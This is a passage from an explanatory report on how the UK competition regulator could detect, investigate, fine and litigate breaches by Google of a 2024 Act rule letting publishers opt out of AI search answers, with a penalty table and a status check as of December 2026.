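4. Each time, the tester records whether an AI answer appeared, which number it gave and whether it linked to the page.

A single answer without the number would not show that the control works, because Google's AI answers vary even when the question stays the same. If a fault let the withheld page into 5% of answers, a tester who asked one question would miss it 95% of the time, while a tester who asked 60 would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If the fault affected 1% of answers, the tester would need about 300 questions for the same confidence. These calculations assume that each answer is independent, which would be wrong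 if Google stored one answer and reused it, so the tester varies the wording and the day.

An answer that contains the number would not prove a breach either, because Google may have found it in a copy on another site, which her opt-out does not cover. The change of number helps a little. If the answer gives 1,347, Google may be relying on an old copy or on a model trained before the opt-out. If it gives 1,362, the information must date from after the change, but it could still come from a copy on another site. The tester can search for copies but cannot be sure of finding them all.

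If Google keeps records of the pages it retrieved for an answer, they could settle the matter, but only the CMA can demand them. Google's ban on scraping also stops publishers from automating hundreds of searches. An independent auditor with access to Google's systems could have overcome both problems, which makes the loss of the baseline audit more serious. Even an auditor could not rely on this kind of test to detect fine-tuning.

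### If the CMA suspects a breach

The CMA can open a conduct investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that Google has broken a requirement. Under section 26 of the 2024 Act, it must send Google a notice that identifies the requirement, describes the suspected conduct and gives deadlines for Google's reply and the CMA's findings. It must publish the notice as soon as reasonably practicable.

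Many disputes may never get that far. The minister Paul Scully told a parliamentary committee that the regime would take a "participative approach", with the CMA's digital markets unit aiming to resolve issues with designated firms (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2023). The CMA can also close an investigation without a finding, or accept legally binding commitments from Google, which could face a fine for breaking them.

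Google can also argue that its conduct did more good than harm. The CMA must close the investigation if Google persuades it that the "countervailing benefits exemption" applies. Section 29 of the 2024 Act sets five conditions, all of which Google has to meet:

- The conduct benefits users or potential users of Google Search.
- The benefits outweigh any harm to competition from the breach.
- The benefits could not be achieved without the conduct.
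- The conduct is proportionate to the benefits.
- The conduct does not eliminate or prevent effective competition.

Suppose Google kept using articles about drug recalls that a newspaper had withheld, because it thought AI answers would be dangerous without them. It could probably show a benefit to users, but it would struggle to meet the third condition if it could get the same warnings from the medicines regulator's website or pay the newspaper for permission. If the exemption did apply, the law would treat Google as though the CMA had found no breach.

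An earlier version of the exemption required the conduct to be "indispensable" to the benefits, according to Bird & Bird's *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumer Bill Passes* (2024). The final wording looks only slightly easier to meet, because Google must still show that the benefits would have been impossible without the conduct.

### Orders and fines

After finding a breach, the CMA can make an enforcement order to deal with it. Clifford Chance's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024) notes that the CMA can also make interim orders. The CMA can fine Google for the breach itself, unless Google had a reasonable excuse.

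The table gives the maximum penalties in the 2024 Act. The amounts in pounds are rough estimates based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about £274 billion.

| Failure | Maximum penalty | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a conduct requirement | 10% of the group's worldwide turnover | £27 billion |
| Breaking an enforcement order or a binding commitment | The same, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day | £27 billion, plus £37 million a day |
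| Failing to report properly, or giving the CMA misleading information | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day | £2.7 billion, plus £37 million a day |
| A nominated officer's failure to prevent a reporting breach | £30,000, plus £15,000 a day | The same |

An enforcement order matters even if the CMA has already fined Google, because the CMA can charge a daily penalty for breaking an order but not for breaking a conduct requirement. It can also ask a court to enforce an order, but the section of the law that allows this does not cover a conduct requirement alone.

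Any fine would probably be far below the maximum. The CMA must take account of its published policy on penalties, which needs ministerial approval. But even 0.1% of Alphabet's turnover would be about £274 million, several times the CMA's upper estimate of the draft publisher rule's annual cost to Google. Google would therefore have little financial reason to break the rule openly, and the greater risk is a breach that nobody detects.

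The penalties for misleading information matter because the CMA relies heavily on Google's reports. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the CMA materially false information also commits a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. This threat is weaker for staff at Google's Californian headquarters, because the offence covers what individuals do abroad only if they are UK nationals or habitually live in the UK.

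### Claims by publishers

A publisher that suffers a loss from a breach can sue Google without waiting for the CMA to act. Under section 101, Google owes its duties to anyone a breach may affect. The publisher can seek damages or an injunction in the ordinary courts or the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court.

If the regional newspaper sued Google for demoting it because it had opted out of AI answers, it would have to prove that Google had done so, that the demotion had caused its loss of visitors, and how much money it had lost. The first would be hard to prove without Google's internal documents. A CMA decision that Google had broken the rule would make it much easier, because the courts must accept such a decision once it is final. The newspaper would still have to prove its own loss.

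A CMA decision binds the courts only once any challenge and further appeals have ended, which could take years. The gardener's losses might also be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Private claims are therefore likely to be most useful to large publishers, and to follow a CMA investigation.

### Challenging the CMA in court

The standard of court review depends on which decision Google challenges. Under section 103 of the 2024 Act, the Tribunal applies the principles of judicial review to a decision to impose a requirement or a finding that Google has broken one. It would ask whether the CMA had acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, so Google could not win just by showing that page-level control was a bad idea. Google might win if the CMA had misread the Act or ignored important evidence. The Tribunal could then quash all or part of the decision and send it back to the CMA.

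Google would have to keep complying during the case unless the Tribunal directed otherwise. Publishers with a sufficient interest can also bring challenges, including against a CMA decision not to act.

Fines have a separate appeal route under section 89, which allows a fuller examination of the merits. Under the Act as passed, only penalty appeals can be "based on the merits", although Bird & Bird describes appeals against the CMA's decisions in general that way. Henderson Chambers' *A new legal dawn for big tech in the UK* (2025) draws the distinction correctly. A House of Lords amendment to the bill, recorded by the UK Parliament, would have applied judicial review principles to penalty appeals as well, but it did not become law.

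Suppose the CMA found that Google had demoted sites for opting out and fined it £500 million. Google could challenge the finding only on the narrower grounds, but could argue more broadly that the fine was unjustified or too high. The two arguments may be hard to separate, because the CMA can impose a fine only for a breach without reasonable excuse.

### The record since June 2026

Google's written plans for the publisher and fair ranking requirements were due in July, but the CMA's notices don't require Google to publish them. On 2 September, the CMA's public page for the publisher requirement, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), showed only one addition since June, a short summary from August.

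A news search on 6 December 2026 found no published implementation plan, audit or compliance report, no conduct investigation and no legal challenge by Google. It also found no formal complaint that Google had broken the rules, though publishers may have complained privately. SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act* reports that the CMA welcomes feedback from interested parties.

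So far, the lack of enforcement provides almost no evidence of whether Google is complying. On the day of that search, most of the publisher requirement had been in force for three days, and the fair ranking requirement would not apply for another eleven days. Only the data portability requirement, which covers an existing tool, had been in force for longer. Henderson Chambers expected a number of court challenges early in the regime, but Google had little reason to bring one quickly over controls it had already started to build.
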